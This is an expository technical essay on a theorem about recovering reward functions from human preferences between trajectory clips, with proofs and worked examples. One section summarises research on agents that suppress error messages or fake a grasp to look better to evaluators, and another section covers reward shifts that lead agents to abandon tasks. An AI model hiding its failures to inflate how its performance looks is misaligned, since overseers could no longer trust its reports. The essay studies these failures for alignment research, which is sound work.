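Axiom 2, *alignment*, concerns the future that a person imagines after a clip. Let π be a policy and P a set of transition probabilities. For a partial trajectory h, let L(h) be the lottery over infinite trajectories that begin with h and then continue according to π and P. The axiom states that there is a pair (π, P) such that, for all h and h′,

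h ⪰∂ h′ exactly when L(h) ⪰ L(h′).

The person prefers one clip to another when they prefer its imagined continuation. The policy π need not match the real agent, and P need not match the real environment, but both must be the same for every clip. The steps inside a clip count as they happened, even if they are impossible under P.

The one restriction on (π, P) is that the long-run frequency of each state must not depend on where the imagined future starts. Marklund and Van Roy interpret this as a belief that every clip has only a temporary effect on what follows.

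To see why the restriction is needed, suppose the manager believes that damage is permanent. She thinks a machine with a sound boiler will make good coffee forever, worth 3 a morning, and one with a cracked boiler will make bad coffee forever, worth 1. She would rather start with a sound boiler than have n mornings of good coffee followed by a crack, however large n is, because after the crack she loses 2 every morning. Among the clips that end in a crack, she prefers those with more good mornings before it. A bootstrapped return can't reproduce both preferences. To match the second, the reward for a good morning must be positive, so for large enough n the total reward exceeds any finite difference in V between a sound boiler and a cracked one, which violates the first.

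If she instead gives the office a 1-in-1,000 chance each morning of replacing a cracked boiler, the long-run frequencies no longer depend on the start. The difference in value is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000, which is large but finite. The axiom therefore allows beliefs about very long-lasting harm, but not about harm that permanently lowers the average reward. This limits its use in the cases where people worry most about irreversible mistakes.

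### What can be aligned

"Aligned" can describe a person, a reward function or an agent, and it means something different for each. A person satisfies the alignment axiom if their choices between clips agree with their preferences between whole futures. A reward function is aligned if it expresses ⪰. An agent is aligned if it behaves as the person wants. Van Roy uses this last sense in calling a policy severely misaligned when it earns the lowest possible average reward.

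The alignment axiom lets us use the person's choices as evidence about ⪰. Despite its name, it does not constrain a machine's behavior. It could hold for a person in a world without artificial agents, and it can hold while an agent is doing great harm.

An aligned reward function doesn't guarantee an aligned agent. An agent that has the office's true rewards but wrongly believes descaling never works will leave the machine clogged. Conversely, a reward of 1 for brewing with a clean machine and 0 for everything else makes the careful policy optimal but doesn't express the office's ranking, because it treats bad coffee and the smell of vinegar as equally good. Marklund and Van Roy therefore say that an aligned reward function *enables* alignment of behaviour.

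### Two people with one goal

Nora and Tom share a solar panel that earns 1 on a sunny day and 0 on a cloudy one. They have no decisions to make, so only their beliefs about the weather can differ. Nora expects each day to be sunny with probability 1/2, whatever the day before was like. Tom thinks that after a sunny day the next day is always cloudy, and that after a cloudy day the next day is sunny with probability 1/4.

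Nora expects an average reward of 0.5. Tom expects sun on one day in five, for an average of 0.2. Subtracting the average from each reward gives the *relative rewards*, from which the relative values follow:

| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reward (sunny, cloudy) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.8, −0.2 |
| Relative value (sunny, cloudy) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.64, −0.16 |
| Score of "sunny, then cloudy" | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 |
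| Score of "cloudy, then sunny" | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | −0.2 + 0.64 = 0.44 |

Each score is the relative reward for the first day plus the relative value of the second. Nora is indifferent between the two clips, and Tom prefers the one that starts with sun.

Both clips contain one sunny day and one cloudy day, so the difference comes from the third day. For Nora, the third day has the same chance of sun after either clip. Tom expects sun with probability 1/4 after "sunny, then cloudy" and with probability 0 after "cloudy, then sunny". For him, the relative value of sun is 0.8 higher than that of cloud, so his scores for the two clips differ by 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.

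Nora and Tom both satisfy the alignment axiom, each with their own imagined future. Their relative rewards differ by 0.3 in both states. This difference doesn't affect how two infinite trajectories compare, because it adds the same amount to every step of each trajectory. Either person's relative rewards therefore express both people's rankings of infinite trajectories, even though they disagree about the clips.

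### Which value functions the axiom allows

The table also shows a constraint on V. Tom's value for a sunny day, 0.64, equals the relative reward for that day plus the value of the cloudy day he expects next (0.8 − 0.16). Nora's value for a sunny day, 0.5, is the average of what she would get if sun followed (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) and if cloud followed (0.5 − 0.5 = 0).

In general, if r is the relative reward and V the relative value of an imagined future, then

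V(s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + V(s′)], summed over actions a and next states s′.

Each V(s) is a weighted average of the numbers r(s, a) + V(s′). Conversely, suppose that (r, V) expresses ⪰∂, r expresses ⪰, and every V(s) is such an average. The weights then provide a policy and transition probabilities. Averaging both sides of the equation for V(s) over the long-run frequencies of the states cancels V and leaves an average reward of 0, so r is already a relative reward. V then matches the relative value up to a constant, which cancels from every comparison. The alignment axiom therefore requires only that each V(s) be such a weighted average and that long-run frequencies not depend on the starting state.

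In terms of clips, this condition is about a state with no steps and all the ways of extending it by one step. At least one extension must be at least as good as the bare state, and at least one must be as good or worse, so the person can't expect every possible next step to be an improvement.

Marklund and Van Roy give an example that breaks this rule. It has two states and one action, with rewards of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and V is 0 in both. Moving from state 1 to state 2 has a bootstrapped return of 1 + 0 = 1, while state 1 with no steps has a return of 0, so the person prefers the move. But the move is the worst way a future from state 1 could begin, because it leads to the worse state, so no imagined future can make it better than state 1 itself. In the formula, both numbers available for state 1 are 1 + 0 = 1, so no average of them can equal 0, the value V gives that state.

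They describe the trouble as a demand for consistency, under which V = 0 everywhere forces r = 0 everywhere. That is true when there is only one action per state. With several actions, V = 0 requires only that the rewards in each state average to 0 under some policy, and the coffee machine meets this requirement. Imagine an agent that brews half the time when the machine is clean and three-quarters of the time when it is clogged:

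clean: ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0

clogged: ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = 0

A manager who judges clips by total reward alone therefore satisfies the alignment axiom. She ranks clips exactly as she would if she expected this haphazard agent to take over when the clip ends. If every reward were 4 higher, all would be positive and no policy could have an average reward of 0.

Marklund and Van Roy handle people who break the rule by enlarging the set of states and actions. Their example adds a fictitious state 3 and a fictitious action 2, both with reward 0, and sets V(3) = 0. The imagined policy always takes action 2, which leads permanently to state 3, so each V(s) equals 0 + 0 = 0, as required. It is as if the person thought everything stopped when the clip ended. A corollary of their alignment theorem then applies the result to the original states and actions, so the person never has to consider the fictitious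 ones.

The same device works for any V. Add an action called "stop" that earns V(s) in state s and leads to an end state where nothing more happens. Then V(s) equals the reward for stopping plus the end state's value of 0, so the condition holds trivially. The axiom therefore no longer restricts V once fictitious actions are allowed. But it still requires one reward function to explain both rankings, with some V added to explain the ranking of clips. Someone who picks clips of spectacular driving because they are fun to watch, but wants a car that drives dully, violates the axiom however many fictitious states we add.

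### Savage's separation of goals and beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy compare their framework to the statistician Leonard Savage's, which in the 1950s derived both utilities and probabilities from choices. In Savage's theory, a person ranks *acts*, each of which has a consequence for every possible state of the world. For example, a person who takes an umbrella stays dry if it rains and has to carry it around if it doesn't. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, there is a utility for each consequence and a probability for each state such that the person prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

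Utility in Savage's theory corresponds to the reward here, and probability corresponds to the imagined future. Savage states his axioms without using either utility or probability, whereas Axiom 1 presupposes rewards and Axiom 2 presupposes transition probabilities. Marklund and Van Roy suggest, as future work, deriving both from more basic conditions similar to Savage's.

Savage's separation of beliefs from desires is incomplete. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, restates the standard objection that the probabilities are unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state of the world, and choices can't establish that it does. Suppose one person thinks rain has probability 0.5. Another thinks it has probability 0.8, but their utilities are 0.625 times as large in rain and 2.5 times as large in dry weather. The two make identical choices, because 0.8 × 0.625 =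 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Their beliefs differ, but within each state they rank the consequences in the same order, with the same relative gaps in utility. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify a person's desires but not their beliefs.

Similarly, with clips, V is 0 in both states for the manager who judges by totals, so the condition on V does not depend on P. Nearly any transition probabilities would satisfy it, and no choice between clips could show which ones she has in mind. This does no harm if the goal is only to learn the reward.

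It also limits what the alignment axiom implies about psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's axioms need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires. Similarly, a manager can satisfy the alignment axiom without ever having thought about a haphazard agent, because the axiom requires only that some hypothetical future fit her choices.

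### Impatience, peaks and endings

The definition of "express" lets γ approach 1, so it cannot capture impatience. Suppose a manager assigns 3 to good coffee and 1 to bad coffee, and discounts at γ = 0.8. If the futures that follow are identical, she prefers good coffee today and bad coffee tomorrow (3 + 0.8 = 3.8) to the reverse order (1 + 2.4 = 3.4). But whatever rewards r assigns to the two coffees, the two orders differ in value by the gap between those rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, which goes to 0. No reward function expresses her preference in this sense, so she violates Axiom 1.

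If someone discounts later coffee because the machine has a 20% risk of being scrapped each morning, that risk belongs in the lotteries, where it explains her preference for good coffee first without any impatience. It doesn't explain why someone who is sure the machine will survive still wants the good coffee today.

People may also judge a clip without adding up its moments. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a rule of thumb by which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In the classic experiment, subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and later did the same but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

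A bootstrapped return can reproduce the effect of the end by giving a higher value to the state with warmer water, but it can't reproduce the effect of the peak. An example is a set of three-step clips made of jolts (J) and quiet moments (Q), all ending in the same state. Someone who judges by the peak finds JQQ and JJQ equally bad, which requires a jolt and a quiet moment to have the same reward. But they also find QQQ better than JQQ, which requires the jolt to have a lower reward.

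However, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the rule is weaker for less intense episodes. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the average of their momentary feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted their ratings, and endings hardly mattered. For clips of equal length, ranking by average and ranking by total give the same order. These studies concern people's memories of their own experiences, so it is unclear how far either finding applies to someone who has just watched a robot.

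### Beliefs that change

The alignment axiom fixes one (π, P) for all clips, but a clip can itself give information about π. *SP3O* (2026) suggests that people can infer an agent's policy from the clip they are watching and extrapolate it to later states and actions.

Extending the model so that people update their beliefs while watching, as Marklund and Van Roy suggest, is harder than it sounds. Suppose someone thinks Nora's and Tom's views of the weather are equally likely to be right. A clip of two sunny days rules out Tom's view, so she now expects an average reward of 0.5. A clip of a sunny day followed by a cloudy one is twice as likely if Tom is right, so it lowers the probability of Nora's view to 1/3 and the expected average to 0.3. Over an infinite future, this difference of 0.2 a day adds up without limit, so no finite V can represent it. She would be choosing a clip because it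 is evidence that the world is better, although the world is the same whichever clip she picks.

A more sensible person would learn from both clips, then judge both by the same revised belief. This makes the comparison within each pair finite again. But the belief can change from one pair to the next, so the person's choices may not fit into a single ranking ⪰∂.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about the agent influence their choices. Their model resembles regret, but it compares each action with the policy that the person imagines the agent following after training, instead of the optimal policy. They recruited 259 people and divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a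 control group watched neither. Each person then compared 15 pairs of videos of the simulated car. In one video of each pair, the car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if executed imperfectly, and in the other it drove more cautiously.

After filtering, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result supports the idea that people imagine a policy and suggests that one short video can change which policy they imagine.

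Dandekar and colleagues want people's beliefs to match what the trained agent will be able to do. A person who expects flawless driving will prefer a path along a cliff, and a clumsy agent trained on that preference may fall off. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they trained agents that took a random action half the time. The average return was −8.45 when the simulated person assumed a flawless agent and −7.36 when the simulated person assumed the correct amount of randomness.

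Their algorithm turns preferences directly into a policy, so a mistaken belief ends up in the agent's behaviour. A learner that estimates r and V separately needs the belief to be constant, but not necessarily correct. This is in tension with Dandekar and colleagues' recommendation to keep showing people the agent's latest behaviour during training. That would make beliefs more accurate but also keep changing them, so the learner would need a new V for each stage of training alongside a single r.

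### What the person and the learner can see

The axioms also assume that the learner and the person describe the world with the same states. Marklund and Van Roy call it a strong assumption that rewards depend on states the learner observes, but they expect it can be relaxed. Van Roy explains that an agent builds its state from its observations by some updating rule, while the person may use a different rule and attach rewards to their own states. The learner then has to infer those states as well as the rewards. In the example of the two coffee hoppers, the manager remembers which hopper the agent used in the morning, but the learner's state records only the time of day. Her ranking satisfies Axiom 1 with her states but violates it with the learner's.

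The alignment axiom also assumes that the person sees the whole clip. They can be wrong about what happens after it, but not about what happened during it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies people who see only part of an agent's behaviour, form a belief about the rest, and choose by the expected return under that belief. In one example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a silent log may mean that it never tried to install a package or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a learner that doesn't account for the person's limited view will select a policy that hides errors.

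Lang and colleagues study policies that maximise how good things look but aren't truly optimal, in cases where what the person sees depends only on the state. They prove that, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise appearances, such a policy must make the person overestimate its performance more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or sacrifice real return to make the person underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification*.

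Even a learner that knows the person's belief exactly may be unable to recover what they want. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose a person who sees this log is 90% sure that nothing was suppressed. Their choices then reveal only 0.9 times the return of an honest success plus 0.1 times the return of a success with suppression. If this sum is 9, the returns could be 10 and 0, or they could be 0 and 90, in which case suppressing errors would be best. When Lang and colleagues gave the learner the correct belief in four simulated cases, it found the optimal policy in three, and in the fourth this kind of ambiguity remained. Marklund and Van Roy say they don't address partial observation and suggest combining this work with the bootstrapped return.

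Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add that a person who sees everything may still be unable to judge it. For example, someone can read every line of an attempted proof and not be able to tell whether it is correct. They therefore describe trajectories by *features*, such as correctness, and model the person's score as the sum of each feature's value times the degree to which the person believes it is present. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was only in front of a ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and people approved. A learning algorithm that is given these beliefs can attribute their approval to grasping the ball.

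This approach also doesn't need Axiom 1, because the features may belong to whole trajectories and don't have to break down into rewards for single steps. But the learner needs a model of what people believe they have seen. Lang and Forré also mention people who understand a trajectory fully but lack access to their own values, and so can't put a number on how good it is. Comparing two clips is easier than assigning numbers, but Axiom 2 still assumes that each choice reflects a settled preference between whole futures.

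## The alignment theorem and its proof

A learner given Nora's and Tom's choices between clips of their solar panel has no information about what either of them believes about the weather. It searches for a reward function r and a value function V that together reproduce the choices, and many pairs may do so. Nora's and Tom's relative rewards both express their shared ranking of futures, but the search may end on a different reward function. The alignment theorem of Marklund and Van Roy guarantees that this function expresses the same ranking.

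Suppose that a person's rankings satisfy the reward representation axiom and the alignment axiom. Then:

1. Some pair (r, V) expresses ⪰∂.
2. For every pair (r, V) that expresses ⪰∂, r expresses ⪰.

Statement 1 shows only that the bootstrapped return can describe the person's choices. The pair (r, V) constructed in its proof depends on the imagined future (π, P), which the learner doesn't know. Statement 2 guarantees that r ranks futures correctly in any pair that fits the whole ranking of clips, so the learner can use whichever such pair it finds, discard V and give r to an agent. Without this guarantee, a reward function could reproduce every choice between clips and still rank futures wrongly, and more clips would not reveal the error.

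### Subtracting the average

Axiom 1 supplies a reward function r\* that expresses ⪰, and Axiom 2 supplies an imagined future (π, P). Let r̄ be the average reward of that future under r\*. It is the same after every clip, because the clip itself is only a finite beginning and the long-run frequencies don't depend on where the future starts. The relative reward is

r̃(s, a) = r\*(s, a) − r̄.

Subtracting r̄ from every reward lowers the discounted return of every infinite trajectory by r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ). This amount grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but it is the same for all trajectories, so comparisons between them don't change.

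Tom's two clips show the effect. He expects an average of 0.2, from a reward of 1 for sun and 0 for cloud. If his imagined weather follows each clip, the discounted returns are:

| γ | Sunny, then cloudy | Cloudy, then sunny | 0.2/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.653 | 2.388 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 20.641 | 20.435 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 200.640 | 200.439 | 200 |

Nearly all of each return comes from the average. Subtracting the last column leaves 0.640 and 0.439 in the bottom row, and these remainders approach Tom's scores of 0.64 and 0.44.

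### Why relative value is finite

The proof needs the limit that defines the relative value Ṽ(s) to exist and be finite. Marklund and Van Roy say it is finite because the expected reward approaches its average, but this reason is incomplete. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … also approach 0, yet their sum grows without bound. The expected reward also need not approach its average. For example, someone who believes that sun and cloud strictly alternate expects relative rewards of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, ….

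The limit exists because there are finitely many states and the imagined policy never changes. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, uses the fact that expected rewards under such a policy split into a periodic part and a part that shrinks exponentially and so has a finite sum. Starting from a sunny day, for example, Tom expects relative rewards of 0.8, −0.2, 0.05, −0.0125, …, where each is −1/4 times the one before. They add up to 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, his value for a sunny day.

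The repeating part averages 0 once r̄ is gone, and discounting then gives it a finite limit. For the person who expects strict alternation, the sum from a sunny day is

0.5 − 0.5γ + 0.5γ² − … = 0.5/(1 + γ),

which approaches 0.25. The undiscounted running total would jump between 0.5 and 0 for ever, and 0.25 is the midpoint. For the general result, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a lemma that David Blackwell published in 1962.

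### From imagined futures to bootstrapped returns

Take a clip h = (s₀, a₀, …, s_T) and the lottery L(h) of futures that begin with it. The first T steps of L(h) are certain, and everything after them starts from s_T. The expected discounted sum of relative rewards therefore has two pieces:

[r̃(s₀, a₀) + γ r̃(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^{T−1} r̃(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] + γ^T × [expected discounted sum from s_T onward].

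The clip is finite, so as γ approaches 1, every power of γ in this formula approaches 1 as well. In the limit, the relative value of L(h) is

r̃(s₀, a₀) + … + r̃(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + Ṽ(s_T).

This is a bootstrapped return, with r̃ as the reward and Ṽ as the value of the final state.

Statement 1 now follows. By the alignment axiom, the person finds h at least as good as h′ exactly when L(h) ⪰ L(h′). Since r\* expresses ⪰, this holds exactly when the discounted return of L(h) minus that of L(h′) has a limit of at least 0. Replacing r\* by r̃ subtracts r̄/(1 − γ) from both returns without changing their difference, so the limit equals the relative value of L(h) minus that of L(h′). The person therefore ranks clips by bootstrapped return, and (r̃, Ṽ) expresses ⪰∂.

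The last step of the proof requires the restriction on long-run frequencies. For the manager who thinks a cracked boiler stays cracked, a clip that ends in a crack has a lower average reward than one that doesn't, so no single r̄ would make both returns finite.

### Why every fit has the right reward

Suppose (r, V) and (r′, V′) both express the person's ranking of clips. To prove Statement 2, we show that r′ = αr + β for some α > 0 and some constant β.

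When clips have equal length and end in the same state, the value of the final state cancels from every comparison, so r and r′ must rank the clips' total rewards in the same order. Applied to one-step clips, this means that r and r′ order individual steps the same way, so they agree on which steps are best and worst. If all steps are equally good, r and r′ are both constant and differ only by a shift. Otherwise, we can rescale each function so that its worst step gets 0 and its best step gets 1. This preserves the ranking of clips of equal length, because it multiplies all of a function's totals by the same positive number and shifts them by the same amount.

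Suppose the rescaled functions still disagree about some step. To make this concrete, let the solar panel also have hazy days. Both functions give 1 to a sunny day and 0 to a cloudy one, but r gives 0.7 to a hazy day and r′ gives 0.6. Now compare two clips that last twenty days and then end in the same state:

| Clip | Total under r | Total under r′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazy days | 14 | 12 |
| 13 sunny days and 7 cloudy days | 13 | 13 |

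The hazy clip is better under r but worse under r′, so the two functions can't both express the same ranking if they differ on hazy days.

The same argument works for any disagreement. Suppose one function assigns a step the value x and the other assigns it a smaller value y. For a long enough clip length N, N(x − y) exceeds 1, so some whole number k lies strictly between Ny and Nx. The two functions then give opposite rankings of a clip that repeats that step N times and a clip of k best steps and N − k worst steps. Twenty steps are enough if x and y differ by more than 0.05.

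Marklund and Van Roy reach the same conclusion with a random clip. At each step they draw the best step with a probability halfway between the disputed values, and otherwise the worst. By the law of large numbers, the clip's average settles near that probability, so a long enough clip separates the two functions. Counting out the steps makes the randomness unnecessary. Both versions use steps over time where utility theory uses lotteries. Thirteen best steps out of twenty replace a 65% chance of the best outcome, much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff measured how good Bangkok was, so the person never has to compare lotteries.

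The theorem assumes that ⪰∂ ranks all finite sequences of states and actions, so the person has to rank even clips that they consider impossible. For example, Tom has to rank a twenty-day clip with thirteen sunny days and seven cloudy ones, which he considers impossible because he thinks that a cloudy day always follows a sunny one.

It remains to return from clips to futures. We know that (r̃, Ṽ) expresses ⪰∂, so if (r, V) does too, then

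r = αr̃ + β = αr\* + (β − αr̄).

The bracket is a constant c, which adds c/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every lottery. The difference in return between two lotteries under r is therefore α times their difference under r\*, so the two differences have the same sign in the limit. Since r\* expresses ⪰, r does too, which completes the proof.

A person's beliefs affect a bootstrapped return only through the value of the final state and the average that relative reward subtracts at every step. In a comparison of two clips, the final value cancels if they end in the same state, and the average cancels if they have the same length. If both conditions hold, the difference between the two returns depends only on the person's goals.

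### Checking the result on Nora and Tom

Suppose a learner fits Tom's ranking with rewards of 4 for sun and −1 for cloud and values of 3.2 and −0.8. These are his relative rewards and values multiplied by 5, so they rank clips as he does. For Nora, the learner might find rewards of 1 and −1 with values of 1 and −1, which are twice her relative rewards and values. Rescaling both reward functions to run from 0 to 1 gives 1 for sun and 0 for cloud in each case, the rewards Nora and Tom share.

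With only two kinds of day, this test is easy, since any reward function that prefers sun to cloud would pass it. The hazy day makes it harder. If a hazy day's true reward is 0.7, Nora and Tom must both prefer the hazy twenty-day clip to the mixed one when both clips end in the same weather. Their expectations of what comes next don't affect this preference, although they do cause the disagreement about "sunny, then cloudy" and "cloudy, then sunny". A learner that fits either person's whole ranking must therefore place haze 0.7 of the way from cloud to sun.

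The coffee machine provides another test, because it has three different rewards. One manager expects the careful policy, whose average reward is 1.8, and another expects the lazy policy, whose average reward is 1. Their relative rewards for good coffee, bad coffee and descaling are 1.2, −0.8 and −4.8 for the first manager, and 2, 0 and −4 for the second. Both managers prefer the clip in which the agent descales a clogged machine to the one in which it brews, the first by 0.8 and the second by 4. Despite this difference, both sets of relative rewards rescale to 1, 2/3 and 0.

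### Restricting the theorem to some states and actions

Some people, such as a manager who judges clips by total reward when every reward is positive, satisfy the alignment axiom only after we add fictitious states and actions. The theorem then applies to the enlarged set, while the learner's data contain only real states and actions. Marklund and Van Roy address this with a corollary. If the axioms hold for states S and actions A, then both statements of the theorem hold for clips and lotteries that stay within any subsets S′ of S and A′ of A.

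Statement 1 still holds on the smaller sets, because a pair that reproduces the ranking of all clips also reproduces the ranking of any subset of them. We can't apply the theorem directly to prove statement 2, because the learner's pair (r, V) is defined only on the smaller sets and may not extend to the larger ones. But we can repeat the uniqueness argument within the smaller sets, choosing the final state from S′ and the best and worst steps from the permitted steps. Every clip in the argument then consists of permitted steps, and we again conclude that r = αr̃ + β on the smaller sets. Therefore r and r\* give the same ranking of lotteries confined to those sets.

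This repetition also shows that the second statement uses little of the alignment axiom. The uniqueness argument doesn't use π or P. It assumes only that there is one pair that expresses the ranking of clips and whose reward expresses the ranking of futures, and it shows that every other pair then has a suitable reward too. The axiom gives a plausible reason why one such pair should exist. The statement also covers people for whom such a pair exists for some other reason, which is why fictitious states, which nobody believes in, don't invalidate it.

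### Clips of different lengths fix the shift

The uniqueness argument uses only comparisons between clips of equal length, so it determines r only up to scale and shift. But ⪰∂ also ranks clips of different lengths, and these comparisons determine the shift.

Consider a clip in which Tom sees one sunny day and four cloudy ones, then ends on another sunny day. The relative rewards add up to 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, so the clip's bootstrapped return is his value for a sunny day. A clip with no steps that consists only of a sunny day has the same return, so Tom is indifferent between the two. Adding a constant β to every reward would raise the longer clip's return by 5β and leave the other's unchanged, which would break the tie unless β is 0.

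In the general case, comparisons among clips of all lengths that end in the same state determine the sign of every whole-number combination of rewards. For instance, comparing three repeats of a step x with two repeats of a step y shows whether 3r(x) − 2r(y) is positive, negative or zero. If two lists of rewards are not positive multiples of each other, some whole-number combination has a different sign under each list. Two reward functions that both express ⪰∂ must therefore be positive multiples of each other, so the r that a learner recovers from the whole ranking is a positive multiple of the relative reward r̃.

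A step with reward 0 therefore earns exactly what the person expects on average, and adding it to a clip changes nothing if the clip still ends in the same state. In welfare economics, Jonsson and Voorneveld's *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018) proposes a similar rule, the Compensation Principle, for streams of well-being across generations. Postponing a stream by one generation leaves it equally good if the generation inserted at the start receives the stream's average. For example, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … are equally good because the second is the first with its average, 1, inserted at the start.

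The shift also lets a learner work out, from the ranking of clips alone, how good the person expects the future to be on average. Tom is indifferent when one day in five is sunny, so he expects sun one day in five. Nora is indifferent when one day in two is sunny, and she would prefer the sunny day with no steps if she were offered Tom's choice. Beliefs affect the recovered reward only through this expected average.

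### When the shift changes behaviour

In an endless task the constant doesn't matter, because every course of action receives it at every step. Knox and colleagues state more generally that adding a constant preserves the best policies if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, as they do in endless tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps. When Van Roy writes that preferences between policies are independent of scale and shift, he is comparing long-run averages in endless tasks.

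If the agent can end the task, however, a constant can change what it does. Suppose the agent looking after the coffee machine can also unplug it for good, and its programmers count the time after that as worth 0. The agent discounts at γ = 0.9. Several managers have the same goals, but each expects a different average reward from the machine, so the learner recovers a different shift from each. For simplicity, the scale stays the same:

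| Rewards given to the agent | Good coffee, bad coffee, descaling | Value of descaling a clogged machine | Value of unplugging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rewards | 3, 1, −3 | 14.1 | 0 |
| from a manager who expects 1 | 2, 0, −4 | 4.1 | 0 |
| from a manager who expects 1.8 | 1.2, −0.8, −4.8 | −1.5 | 0 |
| from a manager who expects 3 | 0, −2, −6 | −6 | 0 |

The agent descales a clogged machine if it has the true rewards or those from the manager who expects neglect. If it has the rewards from the manager who expects careful treatment, it brews until the machine clogs and then unplugs it. The last manager believes a clean machine never clogs, and an agent with her rewards gains nothing by running the machine. The better a person expects the future to be, the sooner an agent trained on their choices will give up. Yet every reward function in the table ranks infinite trajectories the same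 way.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. The probabilities the agent's model assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. They show that death affects the agent's choices in the same way as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, and some available action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The shift has no such effect if the model's probabilities always add up to 1, because the model then leaves no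 chance of death, the one outcome whose reward stays at 0 when the others change.

The remedy is to treat the ending as a state with its own reward, so that this reward shifts with all the others. If the true reward for being unplugged is 0 a day, its relative reward is −1.8 for the manager who expects 1.8. An agent that counts this loss every day values unplugging at −1.8/(1 − 0.9) = −18 and descaling followed by careful treatment at −3.9, so it descales.

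*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests a related device for learners that treat an estimated advantage function as a reward, where an arbitrary constant can also determine whether ending the task is attractive. The device is a final state that loops back to itself forever with a reward of 0. When the training data included these loops, the largest estimated advantage came closer to 0, its correct value, at every training set size.

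For bootstrapped returns, the right way to treat the end of a task depends on what the person imagines. If the manager expects every machine to be unplugged eventually, the average of her imagined future is 0 for every clip, so her relative rewards are the true rewards and counting the end as 0 is correct. If she expects only some machines to be unplugged, and permanently, the long-run frequencies depend on the clip and the alignment axiom doesn't hold. The dangerous case is the one in the table, where the person expects the task to go on indefinitely but the agent can end it.

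### Repairs to the lemmas

Some of the lemmas behind the theorem need corrections. According to Lemma 1, every lottery in the theory has a well-defined average reward if every *state* has a long-run frequency. That assumption is not enough when rewards depend on actions. Suppose there is one state with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The agent alternates between them in runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting with the rewarding action. The state's frequency is always 1, but the average reward keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The assumption should be that every state-action pair has a long-run frequency.

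The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger claim. It uses average rewards only for imagined futures, in which a fixed policy chooses the actions. In these futures, the frequency of a state-action pair is the state's frequency times π(a | s), so it exists whenever the state's frequency does.

The definition of "express" also relies on the difference between two discounted returns having a limit as γ approaches 1. This limit may be infinite, as it is whenever the averages differ, but it may also not exist, even when every average does. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream in which nearly every reward is 0, except for a reward of 1 at steps 4, 12, 48, 240, … and a reward of −1 at steps 6, 24, 120, …, with increasingly long gaps. As γ approaches 1, the stream's discounted return keeps oscillating between 3/4 and 1. It therefore repeatedly rises above and falls below the expected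 return of a lottery that has a 90% chance of paying 1 at the first step and pays nothing after that, so neither the stream nor the lottery is at least as good as the other.

A person who satisfies Axiom 1 therefore has an incomplete ranking of lotteries, at least if the rewards are varied enough to produce such streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a slightly weaker condition, under which one stream is at least as good as another if, for every ε > 0, its lead stays above −ε once γ is close enough to 1. This ranks some pairs that the strict limit leaves open, but not the pair above. They also report that no transitive ranking of infinite streams that treats all times alike and counts every improvement can be both complete and explicitly defined.

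None of this affects the comparisons the theorem relies on. Jonsson shows that when there are finitely many states and actions, the ranking is complete for the streams of expected rewards that fixed policies generate. Putting a finite clip in front of such a stream doesn't change this, so the imagined futures L(h) can always be compared. He also shows that three conditions determine the ranking of these streams: improving a stream always raises its rank, adding the same stream to both sides never changes a comparison, and the Compensation Principle holds. Statement 2 still holds too, although it covers all lotteries, including those that can't be compared. Differences under r are α times those under r\*, so a limit exists for one function exactly when it exists for the other, and r reproduces both the preferences and the gaps in ⪰.

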